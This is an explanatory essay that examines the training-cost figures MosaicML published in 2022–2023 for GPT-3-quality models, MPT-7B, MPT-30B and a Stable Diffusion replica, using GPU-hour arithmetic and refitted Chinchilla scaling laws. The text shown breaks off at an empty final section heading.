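# MosaicML's published training costs for language and diffusion models, 2022–2023

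## What did MosaicML publish, and how is a training run priced?

MosaicML, an American start-up led by chief executive Naveen Rao, sold companies the means to train their own AI models. Between September 2022 and June 2023, its researchers published dollar figures for training familiar kinds of models. They gave about $450,000 for a language model of the quality of GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020; under $50,000 for an image generator comparable to Stable Diffusion, a popular program that turns written descriptions into pictures; and about $200,000 for MPT-7B, one of MosaicML's own language models. In June 2023 the data-software company Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML. The software developer Simon Willison gives the price as $1.3 billion in *Databricks Signs Definitive Agreement to Acquire MosaicML, a Leading Generative AI Platform*.

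Few such prices were public at the time, and most people overestimated them. In *Mosaic LLMs*, MosaicML researchers Venigalla and Li reported a poll of Twitter and LinkedIn users from 22 and 23 September 2022. About 60% put the cost of a GPT-3-quality model above $1 million, and 80% above $500,000.

### Why a seller published low prices

MosaicML sold time on GPUs (graphics processors, the chips most large models train on) and the software to run hundreds of them on one job. Its platform launched training runs, monitored the machines, and restarted from the last saved copy of the model when a machine failed. Clark (2023), in *Import AI 328*, likened the company to a firm improving factory processes at the beginning of industrialization. Its customers ranged from Replit, a coding start-up that trained a small code-writing model, to large firms with archives of their own text. Jonathan Frankle,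 MosaicML's chief scientist, said on The Cognitive Revolution's *Your Model, Your Weights with MosaicML's Abhi Venigalla and Jonathan Frankle* that the large firms came for customization, control and cost. Most of them could otherwise have rented a finished model from a supplier such as OpenAI.

So the company's main obstacle was the belief that training was out of reach, and publishing a low price was a direct way to counter it. Frankle said as much in another interview, Latent Space's *MPT-7B and The Beginning of Context=Infinity*. He said the business was "built around customers creating their own models" and called MPT-7B "a demo in some sense". The model was also a response to a critic on Twitter who had asked for proof of the company's numbers. Frankle rejected the idea that training is a one-time purchase, because customers want newer versions. That gave MosaicML a further reason to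 make the first run look affordable. Outside the company, Willison (2023) likewise wrote in *5th May 2023* that MosaicML was releasing the models mainly to show how inexpensive and powerful its training service was.

A seller's price is likely to show the product at its best, but customers can ask the seller to honour it. The newsletter dblalock (2023), written from inside MosaicML, called an early Stable Diffusion figure of $160,000 "a quote" because the company would train the model at that price for anyone who asked. Venigalla and Li were slightly more cautious, noting that prices might vary with a customer's commitments.

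MosaicML calculated all these figures in GPU-hours, where a GPU-hour is one GPU running for one hour. In each case the GPU was Nvidia's A100, a data-centre chip from 2020 that comes with 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory.

| Date | Model | Published figure | Hardware | Price per GPU-hour | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2022 | Language model of "GPT-3 quality" | about $450,000 | A100-40GB, profiled on 256 | about $2 (inferred) | Projection |
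| January 2023 | Stable Diffusion | about $160,000 | 256 A100s | about $2 | Throughput benchmark |
| April 2023 | Image model comparable to Stable Diffusion 2 | $47,700 | A100-40GB | about $2 (inferred) | Completed run |
| 5 May 2023 | MPT-7B | about $200,000 | 440 A100-40GB | $2 | Completed run |

Several of the original posts are now undated on the Databricks site, so their dates have to be inferred from other sources. The poll places the GPT-3 post after 23 September 2022, and the host of The Cognitive Revolution dated it to September. The newsletter that mentions the $160,000 figure is dated 29 January 2023. The same host dated the cheaper Stable Diffusion run to April, and MosaicML (2023) created the code repository for it on 26 April 2023.

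Venigalla and Li had measured how fast their GPUs could train a model of the right size, but they had not finished training one, and they wrote that its final quality was "still a projection". The $160,000 figure came from a benchmark of throughput, the number of images the GPUs process per second. The benchmark listed six cluster sizes, from 8 GPUs, which would need 259 days and $99,000, to 256 GPUs, which would need 13 days and $160,000. The researchers estimated each training time by dividing the number of images a full run requires by the measured throughput. Even so, the host of The Cognitive Revolution told listeners a few months later that MosaicML had trained Stable Diffusion for under $160,000 in January.

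Estimates based on throughput alone tend to come out low. The completed run of the cheaper image model cost $47,700, but a later estimate of this kind came to just under $42,000. In *How We Trained Stable Diffusion for Less than $50k (Part 3)*, Patel, Yuen and colleagues explained that the estimate leaves out time spent on evaluation and on restarts after hardware failures, which made up about 12% of the actual cost.

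### From arithmetic to dollars

A language model is essentially a very large formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. During training, the computer reads text in small pieces called tokens, each about three-quarters of an English word, predicts the next token, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. Each token requires about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter. The prediction takes two of these, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how the parameter should change takes the other four. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes about 6 × N × D FLOP. Venigalla and Li used this standard approximation in their GPT-3 estimate.

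To turn operations into hours one needs the speed of the GPU. An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations a second at the 16-bit precision usual in training. No real run gets that much out of it, because the chips spend part of their time waiting for memory and for one another. The share of peak speed that goes into the model's own calculations is the utilization, often written MFU. An hour has 3,600 seconds, which gives the formula behind all the language-model figures:

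cost = 6ND ÷ (peak speed × utilization × 3,600) × hourly price

The model's design determines N and D, and Nvidia's specifications give the peak speed. A training company can therefore lower the cost, or appear to lower it, only through utilization and the hourly price.

MPT-7B is the best example to work through because MosaicML gave nearly every input in its announcement, *Introducing MPT-7B*, now on the website of its buyer, Databricks. The run used 440 A100s for about 9.5 days, or 440 × 9.5 × 24 = 100,320 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, it cost $200,640, which is the "~$200k" in the headline.

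The same inputs give the utilization. MosaicML trained MPT-7B, which has 6.7 billion parameters, on 1 trillion tokens, so the run needed about 6 × 6.7 billion × 1 trillion = 4.02 × 10²² FLOP. Dividing that by the 361 million GPU-seconds in 100,320 GPU-hours gives 111 trillion FLOP per second for each GPU, or about 36% of peak.

In the same announcement MosaicML told customers to expect 40–60%. That range isn't directly comparable with the figure calculated from the 9.5-day run, because the 9.5 days include saving checkpoints (copies of the half-trained model), periodic evaluation, and restarts after four hardware failures. At a steady 40% the training alone would have taken about 8.5 days, so one day of interruptions would account for the difference. The 6ND rule also ignores the work of comparing tokens with one another inside the model, which probably adds a little under a tenth for a model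 of this shape. The lower end of the advertised range is therefore believable for this run, but the upper end isn't. At 60% the training would have taken less than six days, which would leave about four days of stoppages in a run that MosaicML described as uneventful.

A buyer who put 50%, the middle of the range, into the formula would have budgeted about $143,000 for a run that cost $200,000.

The natural comparison for judging MPT-7B's $200,000 cost is LLaMA-7B, which Meta released in February 2023. Venigalla, who led the work on MPT-7B, called it "for all practical purposes, a recreation of LLaMA 7B". The two models are the same size and were trained on the same amount of text, and in MosaicML's own tests each came top on six of twelve tasks. *LLaMA* (2023) reports that Meta's 7B model took 82,432 GPU-hours on the 80-gigabyte A100, and MPT-7B took about 22% more. The comparison is loose,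 since the two teams may have counted evaluation and restarts differently. The 80-gigabyte card also has more memory and usually reaches a higher utilization, though its peak arithmetic speed is no higher.

MosaicML's price list allows for that difference in hardware. In May 2023 it charged $2.50 an hour for the larger card. At that rate, repeating Meta's 82,432-hour run on MosaicML's platform would have cost $206,000, within 3% of the bill for MPT-7B. The LLaMA paper does not report what Meta spent on its own machines. MPT-7B put a public price on training this class of model and, unlike LLaMA, came with a licence for commercial use, but it did not make such models cheaper to train.

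That price rose by a quarter in under seven weeks. The notes to the cost tables in Databricks' *MPT-30B* list the 40-gigabyte A100 at $2.50 per GPU-hour on 22 June 2023, when MosaicML announced that larger model. At the new rate, the 100,320 GPU-hours of MPT-7B would have cost about $250,000, with no change in the model, the chips or the software. GPU-hours are therefore a safer unit than dollars for judging technical progress, and a reader who has only a dollar figure needs the hourly rate behind it.

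### What the price of one run leaves out

These costs cover only the GPU-hours of the final run that produced each model, and exclude the work that made that run possible.

In MosaicML's case, much of that work is on record. According to the MPT-7B announcement, a small team built the models "in only a few weeks", including data preparation. Venigalla told Latent Space that the effort had taken six to twelve months. Both can be true, because the few weeks built on earlier work. Frankle recalled that some months before, sudden jumps in the error had been ruining runs even at the 7-billion-parameter scale, and staff had been getting up at two in the morning to find out which machine had failed. The $200,000 excludes those failed runs, the wages of the roughly 15 researchers on the team, and the trials of different mixtures of training text. Those trials were so extensive that Frankle joked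 Venigalla had wanted to kill him for using all the GPUs on data and none on training the model.

Staff costs are hard to compare with chip costs at a small private company, but there is an estimate for a large one. The research group Epoch AI used press reports to estimate Anthropic's total expenses in 2025 at $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for research and training compute and $2.7 billion for running models for customers. That leaves $2.9 billion for staff and everything else, or about 70 cents for each dollar of research and training compute.

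A rental price includes the seller's margin, which a laboratory with its own GPUs would not pay. MosaicML did not own all the machines it rented out. Oracle's cloud division hosted the A100s used for most of the MPT-30B run, and the cloud company CoreWeave hosted the newer chips used to finish it. The hourly rate had to cover the host's charge before MosaicML earned anything. If MosaicML set low prices to win customers, its own margin may have been small or negative.

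The most famous training cost calculated this way came from the Chinese company DeepSeek, not MosaicML. In December 2024 DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3, a language model that performed comparably to the leading closed models of the time. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives its training cost as $5.576 million, which is 2.788 million GPU-hours multiplied by $2 per hour, the same kind of calculation as for MPT-7B. The chips were H800s, a version of Nvidia's H100 made for the Chinese market, and 2.664 million of the hours went into the main training on text. DeepSeek assumed $2 as a plausible rental price, whereas MosaicML was offering to sell at its price. The report states that the figure covers only the "official training" of the model and excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". An ablation is a trial in which researchers remove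 or change one ingredient to see what it contributes.

*Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), written within weeks of the company's next release, omits the qualification and gives the $5.6 million as one-fiftieth of the cost of comparable models. That ratio is meaningful only if the rivals' costs also cover just the rent for a single run, and exclude research, failed attempts and the purchase of a data centre.

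Some developers have since stopped giving a single dollar figure for training. *Olmo 3* (2025), which describes a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, cites DeepSeek's $5.576 million as an example of such a figure and reports the elapsed time of training instead. Two months later, a table in *Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026), a guide for governments, still listed the updated Olmo 3.1 at about $2.75 million, which is its 1.376 million GPU-hours multiplied by $2.

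The Olmo models also provide the most detailed evidence of how much computing happens outside the final run. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) counts every GPU-hour that went into Olmo 3. The final runs took 1.49 million GPU-hours, and development (trial runs, failed runs and ablations) took another 6.85 million, or 82% of the total. At $2 an hour, the final runs would cost about $3 million and the whole project nearly $17 million, excluding a separate 4.9 million hours on other chips to generate training data.

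Final runs also used a minority of the computing in studies of other developers. For Epoch AI, Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, studied OpenAI's spending in 2024 and the stock-market filings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. According to Morrison and colleagues, they found that final runs made up 10–23% of research computing at the three companies. That share is necessarily low because a company's research budget also pays for models it never releases and for ideas meant for later models. *Environmental Footprint of GenAI Research* (2026) reports that final runs used between 0.9% and 15.5% of the computing for Moshi, a speech model, depending on the component and the stage of training. The share was much higher for Moshi's language model, its most conventional component, than for the rest.

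Multiplying MosaicML's figures by five on this basis would be a mistake, because much of Olmo 3's development went into the later stages that turn a trained model into an assistant or a reasoner, where experiments used more than 91% of the computing. MPT-7B had little of this later work. For the initial training on text, development took 68.5% of Olmo 3's GPU-hours, and Morrison and colleagues had found about 50% in an earlier project that consisted mostly of such training. Meta's figures for LLaMA imply a share of about 71%. Its researchers estimated that developing the models used 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, of which the four final runs accounted for only 777.

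If development took 50% to 71% of the GPU time behind MPT-7B, all of that time would have cost about $400,000 to $700,000 at MosaicML's May 2023 price. This range is rough because the development share comes from other laboratories. It would also be unfair to assign all of the development cost to one model, since MosaicML later sold customers the training recipes and restart software it had worked out along the way.

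## Did $450,000 buy a model as good as GPT-3?

The $450,000 that MosaicML quoted in September 2022 was probably not enough to train a model as good as GPT-3. The company based the figure on a measured training speed, which held up, but relied on another laboratory's formula for the claim of GPT-3 quality. The 30-billion-parameter model that MosaicML released nine months later beat GPT-3 on most of the tests the company reported, but it took 72% more computation than the September plan and cost somewhere between $700,000 and $900,000.

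### A measured speed and a predicted quality

Venigalla and Li timed the training of models with 1.3 billion to 70 billion parameters on a cluster of 256 A100s, using about 4 million tokens per step. Training repeats much the same work throughout, so they could estimate the time for a full run from a short measurement. To match GPT-3, they proposed training a 30-billion-parameter model on 610 billion tokens. OpenAI trained GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens.

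A footnote to the phrase "GPT-3 quality" defined quality as "predicted eval loss using the Chinchilla scaling law". Loss measures how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. It is the average, over all tokens, of the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a loss of about 2.08, roughly what Venigalla and Li predicted for both models.

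A scaling law is a formula that researchers fit to many small training runs in order to predict larger ones. At DeepMind, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models of 70 million to 16 billion parameters and fitted this formula to their losses:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N and D are the numbers of parameters and tokens, as in the cost formula. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. A/N^α is the loss added by limiting the number of parameters, and B/D^β is the loss added by limiting the amount of training text. The paper gives E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

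With those constants, GPT-3's penalty is 0.061 for size and 0.251 for text, so it was short of text far more than of parameters. Cutting the model to 30 billion parameters raises the size penalty by 0.050, and training it on 610 billion tokens lowers the text penalty by 0.045, so the loss barely changes. But the computation depends on the number of parameters times the number of tokens, so it falls 65%, from 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP for GPT-3 to 1.10 × 10²³ for the smaller model.

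Such a large saving was possible because developers had been following a 2020 scaling law, which implied that a laboratory with ten times the computing power should make its model 5.5 times larger but use only 1.8 times as much text. Hoffmann and colleagues found that model size and the amount of text should grow at the same rate, with about 20 tokens per parameter. They tested this by training Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, with the same amount of computation as DeepMind's own 280-billion-parameter Gopher, and Chinchilla did better on nearly every task.

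### Redoing the prediction

Venigalla and Li reported a predicted loss of 2.078 for GPT-3 and 2.071 for the 30-billion-parameter model, which puts the cheaper model slightly ahead. The constants printed in the DeepMind paper instead give 2.002 and 2.007, so GPT-3 comes out slightly ahead. Changing the exponent β from 0.28 to 0.27 reproduces MosaicML's figures to the third decimal, so the most likely explanation is an error in one digit. The error raises the part of the predicted loss due to limited training text by about 30% for both models, which favours the model trained on more text.

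Differences of 0.005 or 0.007 are too small to be conclusive, but the constants themselves have a more serious problem. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 of DeepMind's data points from the position and colour of the dots in a published chart, then refitted the formula. DeepMind's version fitted these points poorly because its fitting program had stopped too early, as one of the lead authors later confirmed, and because DeepMind's paper had rounded β from 0.2849 to 0.28. The rounding alone raises the text penalty by about 13% for a model trained on 100 billion tokens. The early stop also made the error ranges too narrow. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate that valid ranges of that width would have required about 600,000 training runs.

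Their own fit has E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. It makes GPT-3's text penalty 0.132, about half the original value, so training on more text reduces the loss by less. The 30-billion-parameter model's predicted loss is then 0.020 higher than GPT-3's. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) gives another set of constants, fitted to DeepMind's experiments on C4, a different collection of web text. With those constants, the smaller model's predicted loss is 0.019 higher.

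| Constants | GPT-3 | 30B model, 610B tokens | 30B model compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| As reported by Venigalla and Li | 2.078 | 2.071 | 0.007 better |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, as printed | 2.002 | 2.007 | 0.005 worse |
| Hoffmann and colleagues, before rounding | 1.976 | 1.987 | 0.011 worse |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 2.009 | 2.029 | 0.020 worse |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 2.059 | 2.078 | 0.019 worse |

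Losses can be compared only within a row, since each fit has its own value of E. A gap of 0.020 means that the smaller model gives the correct next token about 2% less probability on average. At this scale, closing even a gap that small takes a great deal more text. With the refitted constants, the 30-billion-parameter model needs about 1.1 trillion tokens to match GPT-3. That is 1.99 × 10²³ FLOP, which is 37% less than GPT-3 used instead of 65% less, and it would cost about $820,000 at the September price per operation. Changing the model's size would hardly help, since the combination that matches GPT-3 with the least computation, about 41 billion parameters and 780 billion tokens, takes only 4% less than the 30-billion-parameter model.

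The refit supports MosaicML's choice of 20 tokens per parameter but undermines the comparison with GPT-3. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that the best ratio of tokens to parameters is proportional to C raised to the power (α − β)/(α + β), where C is the total computation. If α and β are equal, the ratio never changes. DeepMind's unrounded exponents make the power 0.087, so the ratio rises by half with every hundredfold increase in computation. At Chinchilla's scale, the original formula gives a best ratio of about 70 tokens per parameter, although DeepMind trained Chinchilla on 20. The refitted exponents are nearly equal, and the ratio stays close to 20.

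All these predictions extrapolate well beyond the data, because DeepMind's experiments at fixed budgets stopped at 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, about a hundredth of what GPT-3 took. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) fitted the formula to DeepMind's smaller runs and used it to predict the larger ones. The errors grew as the gap in computation widened, so the 0.020 is uncertain. Still, every published set of constants in the table predicts that the smaller model is worse, and the only result in its favour depends on the wrong exponent.

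### Why equal loss would not mean equal quality

The formula's only inputs are the number of parameters and the number of tokens, so it doesn't account for the choice of text, how the text is tokenized or the details of the model's design. Its prediction of 2.002 for "GPT-3" therefore applies to a model of GPT-3's size trained on DeepMind's text with DeepMind's methods, not to the model OpenAI built.

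Models with nearly the same predicted loss can score very differently on tests. DeepMind trained Gopher on 300 billion tokens, the same number OpenAI used for GPT-3, and Gopher's greater size lowers its predicted loss by only about 0.01. Yet on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, Hoffmann and colleagues list 60.0% for Gopher and 43.9% for GPT-3. On LAMBADA, which asks for the last word of a passage, GPT-3 was ahead, with 76.2% against 74.5%, despite its slightly higher predicted loss.

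Venigalla and Li did cite evidence from real models. They wrote that AlexaLM-20B, a 20-billion-parameter model whose makers had followed the same advice, outperformed GPT-3, and that Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU. This was good evidence that smaller models trained on more text could beat GPT-3. Chinchilla is weaker support for the price, though, because it took nearly twice as much computation as GPT-3, and MosaicML was proposing to use about a third of GPT-3's.

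### Was the price realistic?

At $2 per GPU-hour, $450,000 buys 225,000 GPU-hours, or about 37 days on 256 GPUs. To perform 1.10 × 10²³ FLOP in that time, the A100s would have to run at 43% of their peak speed. Venigalla and Li reported regularly getting more than 40% of peak from a 13-billion-parameter model on the same number of GPUs, so the price is consistent with their measurements.

Four months later, Dylan Patel's *The AI Brick Wall* (2023), written for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis, put the optimal cost of the same model at $326,000. Patel assumed a rate of $1.50 per GPU-hour, based on a survey of companies renting large clusters, which implies about 217,000 hours, nearly the same as MosaicML's number. His lower hourly rate accounts for about $109,000 of the $124,000 difference between the two figures. MosaicML's price also covered software that, in Patel's view, greatly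 reduced the number of engineers a customer would need. His figure left out staff, data preparation and recovery from failures.

Cerebras, a competitor that makes a computer chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, listed the same price as MosaicML, a fixed $2.5 million, for a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. For a 20-billion-parameter model trained on 400 billion tokens, it charged $525,000, more than MosaicML quoted for over twice the computation.

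MosaicML's price per operation can also be used to isolate the new recipe's effect on cost. On the same machines, at the same utilization, GPT-3's original recipe would have cost about $1.3 million. The roughly 60% of respondents in MosaicML's poll who guessed more than $1 million were therefore about right for a model built the way OpenAI had built GPT-3. Most of them had probably missed the DeepMind paper, then six months old.

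People soon repeated the claim without its qualifications. By the spring of 2023, the host of The Cognitive Revolution was introducing MosaicML as the first company to offer "GPT-3 quality models for $500,000". MosaicML did offer to run the training at about that price, but it could not yet show customers a model produced this way.

### What MosaicML eventually trained

MosaicML released MPT-30B in June 2023. The model had the planned 30 billion parameters, but MosaicML trained it on 1.05 trillion tokens instead of 610 billion. The run took two months, according to Databricks. MosaicML used A100s for the first trillion tokens, at an average utilization above 46%, and H100s, Nvidia's next generation of chips, for the last 50 billion. That final stage extended the passages the model could handle to 8,000 tokens, four times the previous length.

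Training MPT-30B took 1.89 × 10²³ FLOP, or 60% of what GPT-3 took. MPT-30B scored higher than GPT-3 on six of the nine tasks that MosaicML compared, which is modest evidence that it was better. If the two models were equally good and each result were a coin toss, MPT-30B would win six or more tasks about a quarter of the time. MosaicML also copied GPT-3's scores from OpenAI's paper and did not rerun the tests, so the two models may have seen the questions in different formats. MPT-30B was probably about as good as GPT-3 or slightly better.

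That is close to what the scaling law predicts with the constants refitted by Besiroglu and colleagues, which give a loss of 2.010 for MPT-30B and 2.009 for GPT-3. The agreement is partly luck, because loss tracks performance on tasks only loosely, but it suggests that matching GPT-3 with the methods of the time took closer to 60% of its computation than to 35%.

MosaicML had another reason to use more text. The Chinchilla law minimizes the cost of training but leaves out the cost of running the model afterwards, which rises with the number of parameters. ZenML's *Training and Deploying MPT*, a summary of a conference talk by a MosaicML engineer, reports that the company learned this by training models that were expensive to host. The engineer advised training a smaller model for longer than the law recommends. MosaicML also chose the size of MPT-30B so that it would fit on a single GPU.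 The extra tokens therefore do not prove that the company had found the September recipe inadequate, but they do mean that its comparison with GPT-3 tested a more expensive recipe.

Rao, MosaicML's chief executive, put the cost of MPT-30B at $700,000 in VentureBeat's *MosaicML challenges OpenAI with its new open source language model*. The reported inputs imply that training on a trillion tokens at 46% utilization takes about 348,000 A100-hours. At the $2.50 an hour that MosaicML was charging by the day of release, those hours cost $870,000, and the H100 stage adds perhaps $36,000. At the earlier rate of $2, the A100-hours cost $697,000, almost exactly Rao's figure. A run made entirely on H100s would have cost $714,000 at their list price of $5 an hour, since MosaicML measured each H100 as 2.44 times as fast. Rao may have meant either of these, but the old A100 rate seems slightly more likely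 because most of the run took place on A100s before the new price list.

The company's publicity made the saving sound much larger. AIwire's *MosaicML Releases Open-Source MPT-30B LLMs, Trained on H100s* (2023) reprints the press release, which describes the cost as "orders of magnitude lower than estimates for the original GPT-3". The phrase is defensible if GPT-3 cost tens of millions of dollars, as Rao told VentureBeat. But the often-quoted estimate for GPT-3's computing is $4.6 million, which is less than seven times $700,000 and so less than one order of magnitude higher. The news site SiliconANGLE (2023) wrongly reported "orders of magnitude lower compute", when by MosaicML's own count the computation had fallen by 40%.

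GPT-3 was also three years old by then and no longer the best model. In The Decoder's *MPT-30B new open source language model competes with OpenAI*, Rao acknowledged that OpenAI's GPT-4 was still clearly better.

SemiAnalysis' *GPT Model Training Competition Heats Up*, written in late 2022, reported that MosaicML aimed to cut the cost of GPT-3 quality from $450,000 to $100,000. Better software alone could not have achieved this. At $2 an hour, $100,000 buys 50,000 A100-hours, and even at constant peak speed the chips could perform only about half the necessary operations in that time. MosaicML needed much cheaper hours, much faster chips or a recipe that used far less computation. The H100 was 2.44 times as fast as the A100 at twice the hourly price, which reduced the cost by 18%. At June 2023 prices, the September recipe would have cost about $530,000 on A100s and $435,000 on H100s.

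## How did the price of training Stable Diffusion fall below $50,000?

Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, said the original model cost about $600,000 to train. MosaicML's comparable model cost $47,700 in April 2023, less than a twelfth as much. A lower hourly price cut the cost by a factor of two, and running on fewer GPUs at once probably cut it by another factor of 1.3. The remaining fivefold reduction came mostly from better software and engineering, although the two figures are for different versions of the model.

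### What MosaicML trained and what it reused

Stable Diffusion has three main parts. An image encoder compresses each picture from 512 by 512 pixels to a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point. A text encoder turns the caption into numbers that represent its meaning. The U-Net, a network of about 865 million parameters, learns to remove noise. During training, the computer adds random noise to a compressed picture, and the U-Net predicts that noise with the caption as a guide. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise, removes a little at a time, and decodes the result into pixels.

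MosaicML trained only the U-Net "from scratch" and used existing text and image encoders unchanged. The text encoder in Stable Diffusion 2 comes from OpenCLIP ViT-H/14, a model that the open-data group LAION trained to match pictures with captions. Cherti, Beaumont and colleagues (2023) report in *Reproducible scaling laws for contrastive language-image learning* that this training took 824 A100s 279 hours, or about 230,000 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $460,000, almost ten times as much as MosaicML's run.

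Stable Diffusion needs only the text half of that model, which has 354 million of the model's 986 million parameters, according to *LARGE SCALE OPENCLIP* (Beaumont, 2022). LAION also released the model for anyone to use, so it was reasonable for MosaicML to leave the cost of training it out of the price. A customer who wanted to control everything that went into the system, perhaps for copyright reasons, would have had to pay much more.

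### The published figures

Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, gave the $600,000 figure on Twitter in 2022. The Decoder's *Training cost for Stable Diffusion was just $600,000* reports that the company used 256 A100s for a total of 150,000 GPU-hours, which Mostaque priced at market rates. This is $4 per GPU-hour. Clark instead cites Mostaque for a price of around $300,000. At $2 per GPU-hour, the same 150,000 hours would cost $300,000, so the two reports may differ only in the hourly rate.

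MosaicML's January 2023 benchmark put the cost of training Stable Diffusion at $99,000 on 8 A100s, $125,000 on 128, and $160,000 on 256. Using more GPUs shortens training but raises the total cost, because the GPUs have to exchange results after every training step and spend part of their time waiting for one another. Training on 256 GPUs was only 20 times faster than on 8, despite using 32 times as many. A customer who chose 256 GPUs over 128 would have paid $35,000 more to get the model about eight days earlier.

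The $47,700 run followed in April. At $2 per GPU-hour, it used about 23,850 GPU-hours. Patel and colleagues do not say how many GPUs it ran on, but it was most likely 128. They measured their improvements on 128 GPUs, and the threefold saving they claim over their own baseline fits the January price for 128 GPUs better than the January price for 256.

### Where the software savings came from

The first improvement was a bug fix. The U-Net's attention layers relate parts of the picture to one another and to the caption. MosaicML was already using a fast version of these layers in January, but a setup mistake wasted memory on one of the GPUs. Fixing it let each GPU process eight pictures at a time instead of four, and A100s work more efficiently on larger batches.

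MosaicML then ran the encoders before training instead of during it. Training went through the pictures twice at 256 by 256 pixels and five times at 512 by 512, so encoding them on every pass would have repeated a lot of work. Encoding everything in advance took 3,784 A100-hours and cost about $7,600. In its code documentation, MosaicML estimates that encoding during training would add 40%, or about $13,500 on 128 GPUs, to the cost of training the U-Net. The net saving was therefore around $6,000.

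Advance encoding also makes a project less flexible. Xiao and Chen (2024), in *Reducing the Cost of Pre-training Stable Diffusion by 3.7x with Anyscale*, point out that changing how the pictures are prepared means processing the whole dataset again. Random cropping, which shows the model a different part of a picture on each pass, requires storing several copies.

MosaicML next lowered the precision of the normalization layers, which keep the numbers inside the network within a stable range. Standard practice was to run these layers at 32-bit precision for safety, but MosaicML ran them at 16 bits and got identical loss curves. The direct gain in speed was modest, but the change also saved memory. With this and the memory freed by removing the encoders, each GPU could process 16 pictures at a time, four times as many as at the start.

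With 128 GPUs processing 16 pictures each, a single pass covered the full batch of 2,048 pictures used for each weight update. Updating the weights then became a bottleneck because every GPU updated its own complete copy of the model. MosaicML divided the work so that each GPU updated a small share of the weights and sent the result to the others.

The last saving came from averaging the network's weights over only the final 50,000 of 1.4 million training steps. The finished Stable Diffusion 2 is a running average of the weights during training. At each step, the new average is 0.9999 times the old one plus 0.0001 times the latest weights. Updating the average takes time because all the weights have to be read and written. After 50,000 updates, the weights from before those updates make up only 0.9999 to the power of 50,000, or about 0.7%, of the average, so MosaicML could skip the earlier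 averaging with little effect on the result.

Together, the changes made training on the larger pictures 2.71 times as fast on 128 GPUs. *CommonCanvas* (Gokaslan, Cooper and colleagues, 2024), written partly by the same MosaicML researchers, found that encoding in advance helped most with small pictures and dividing the updates helped most on large clusters. The savings are real because the network stayed the same size and processed the same number of pictures.

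The changes also removed most of the extra cost of training faster on more GPUs. In January, a run on 128 GPUs cost 26% more than a run on 8. With all the changes, the supplement to *CommonCanvas* gives $41,710 for 128 GPUs and $38,800 for 8, a difference of under 8%. The $41,710 is MosaicML's later estimate based on throughput and includes the $7,600 for advance encoding.

### How much of the fall was real?

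Chase and Effron (2023), investors at the venture-capital firm Redpoint, wrote in *The Rapidly Decreasing Costs of AI* that training costs had fallen "10x in less than a year". Their evidence was the drop in the cost of training Stable Diffusion from $600,000 to $50,000. The published figures show this drop in four steps.

| Change | Cost before | Cost after | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pricing GPU-hours at $2 instead of $4 | $600,000 | $300,000 | 2.0 |
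| From Stability AI's run to MosaicML's January estimate, both on 256 GPUs | $300,000 | $160,000 | 1.9 |
| From 256 GPUs to 128 | $160,000 | $125,000 | 1.3 |
| From the January estimate to the completed run | $125,000 | $47,700 | 2.6 |

The first step in the fall came from a change in the assumed price of an A100. Nothing suggests that the market price halved in those nine months, and Xiao and Chen were still quoting Amazon's on-demand price at $5.12 per GPU-hour in 2024. Chase and Effron name cheaper GPUs as a second cause of the fall, but their example is a different chip, the Nvidia T4, whose hourly price fell from $0.95 in August 2019 to $0.35 in mid-2023. That is about 23% a year, far too slow to explain a halving in nine months.

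The second step is harder to interpret because it compares a finished run of the first Stable Diffusion with a projection for the second. dblalock credited the saving almost entirely to system-level work, such as faster data loading and better cluster management, rather than to changes in the training recipe. The third step saves money for a customer who can wait, but it isn't a technical advance.

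The January estimate was also probably too high, which makes the last step in the table look larger than it was and the second look smaller. In January MosaicML used a single speed for all 2.87 billion pictures, apparently the speed for 512-pixel ones. Later it priced the 1.13 billion smaller pictures at their own, much faster speed. Pricing them at the slower speed would add about $10,500 to the $41,710 estimate.

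GPU-hours fell from 150,000 to 23,850, a little over sixfold. If using fewer GPUs accounts for a factor of 1.3, the remaining reduction is about fivefold. Patel and colleagues claim an eightfold reduction because they compare their run with the 200,000 A100-hours that Stability AI reported for Stable Diffusion 2. That model is a closer match to the one they trained, but its run may have included more training. *Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) lists 3.9 billion training images beside the same 200,000 hours for version 2.1, compared with 2.87 billion for MosaicML's model. If the hours cover all 3.9 billion, GPU-hours per image also fell about sixfold.

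Redpoint's "10x" is therefore correct as a ratio of two published prices, but it overstates the technical progress by nearly a factor of two. Chase and Effron also apply it to training in general, although it comes from a single image generator. The only other price they give is $200,000 for a high-quality language model, with no earlier price for comparison.

### Was the cheaper model as good?

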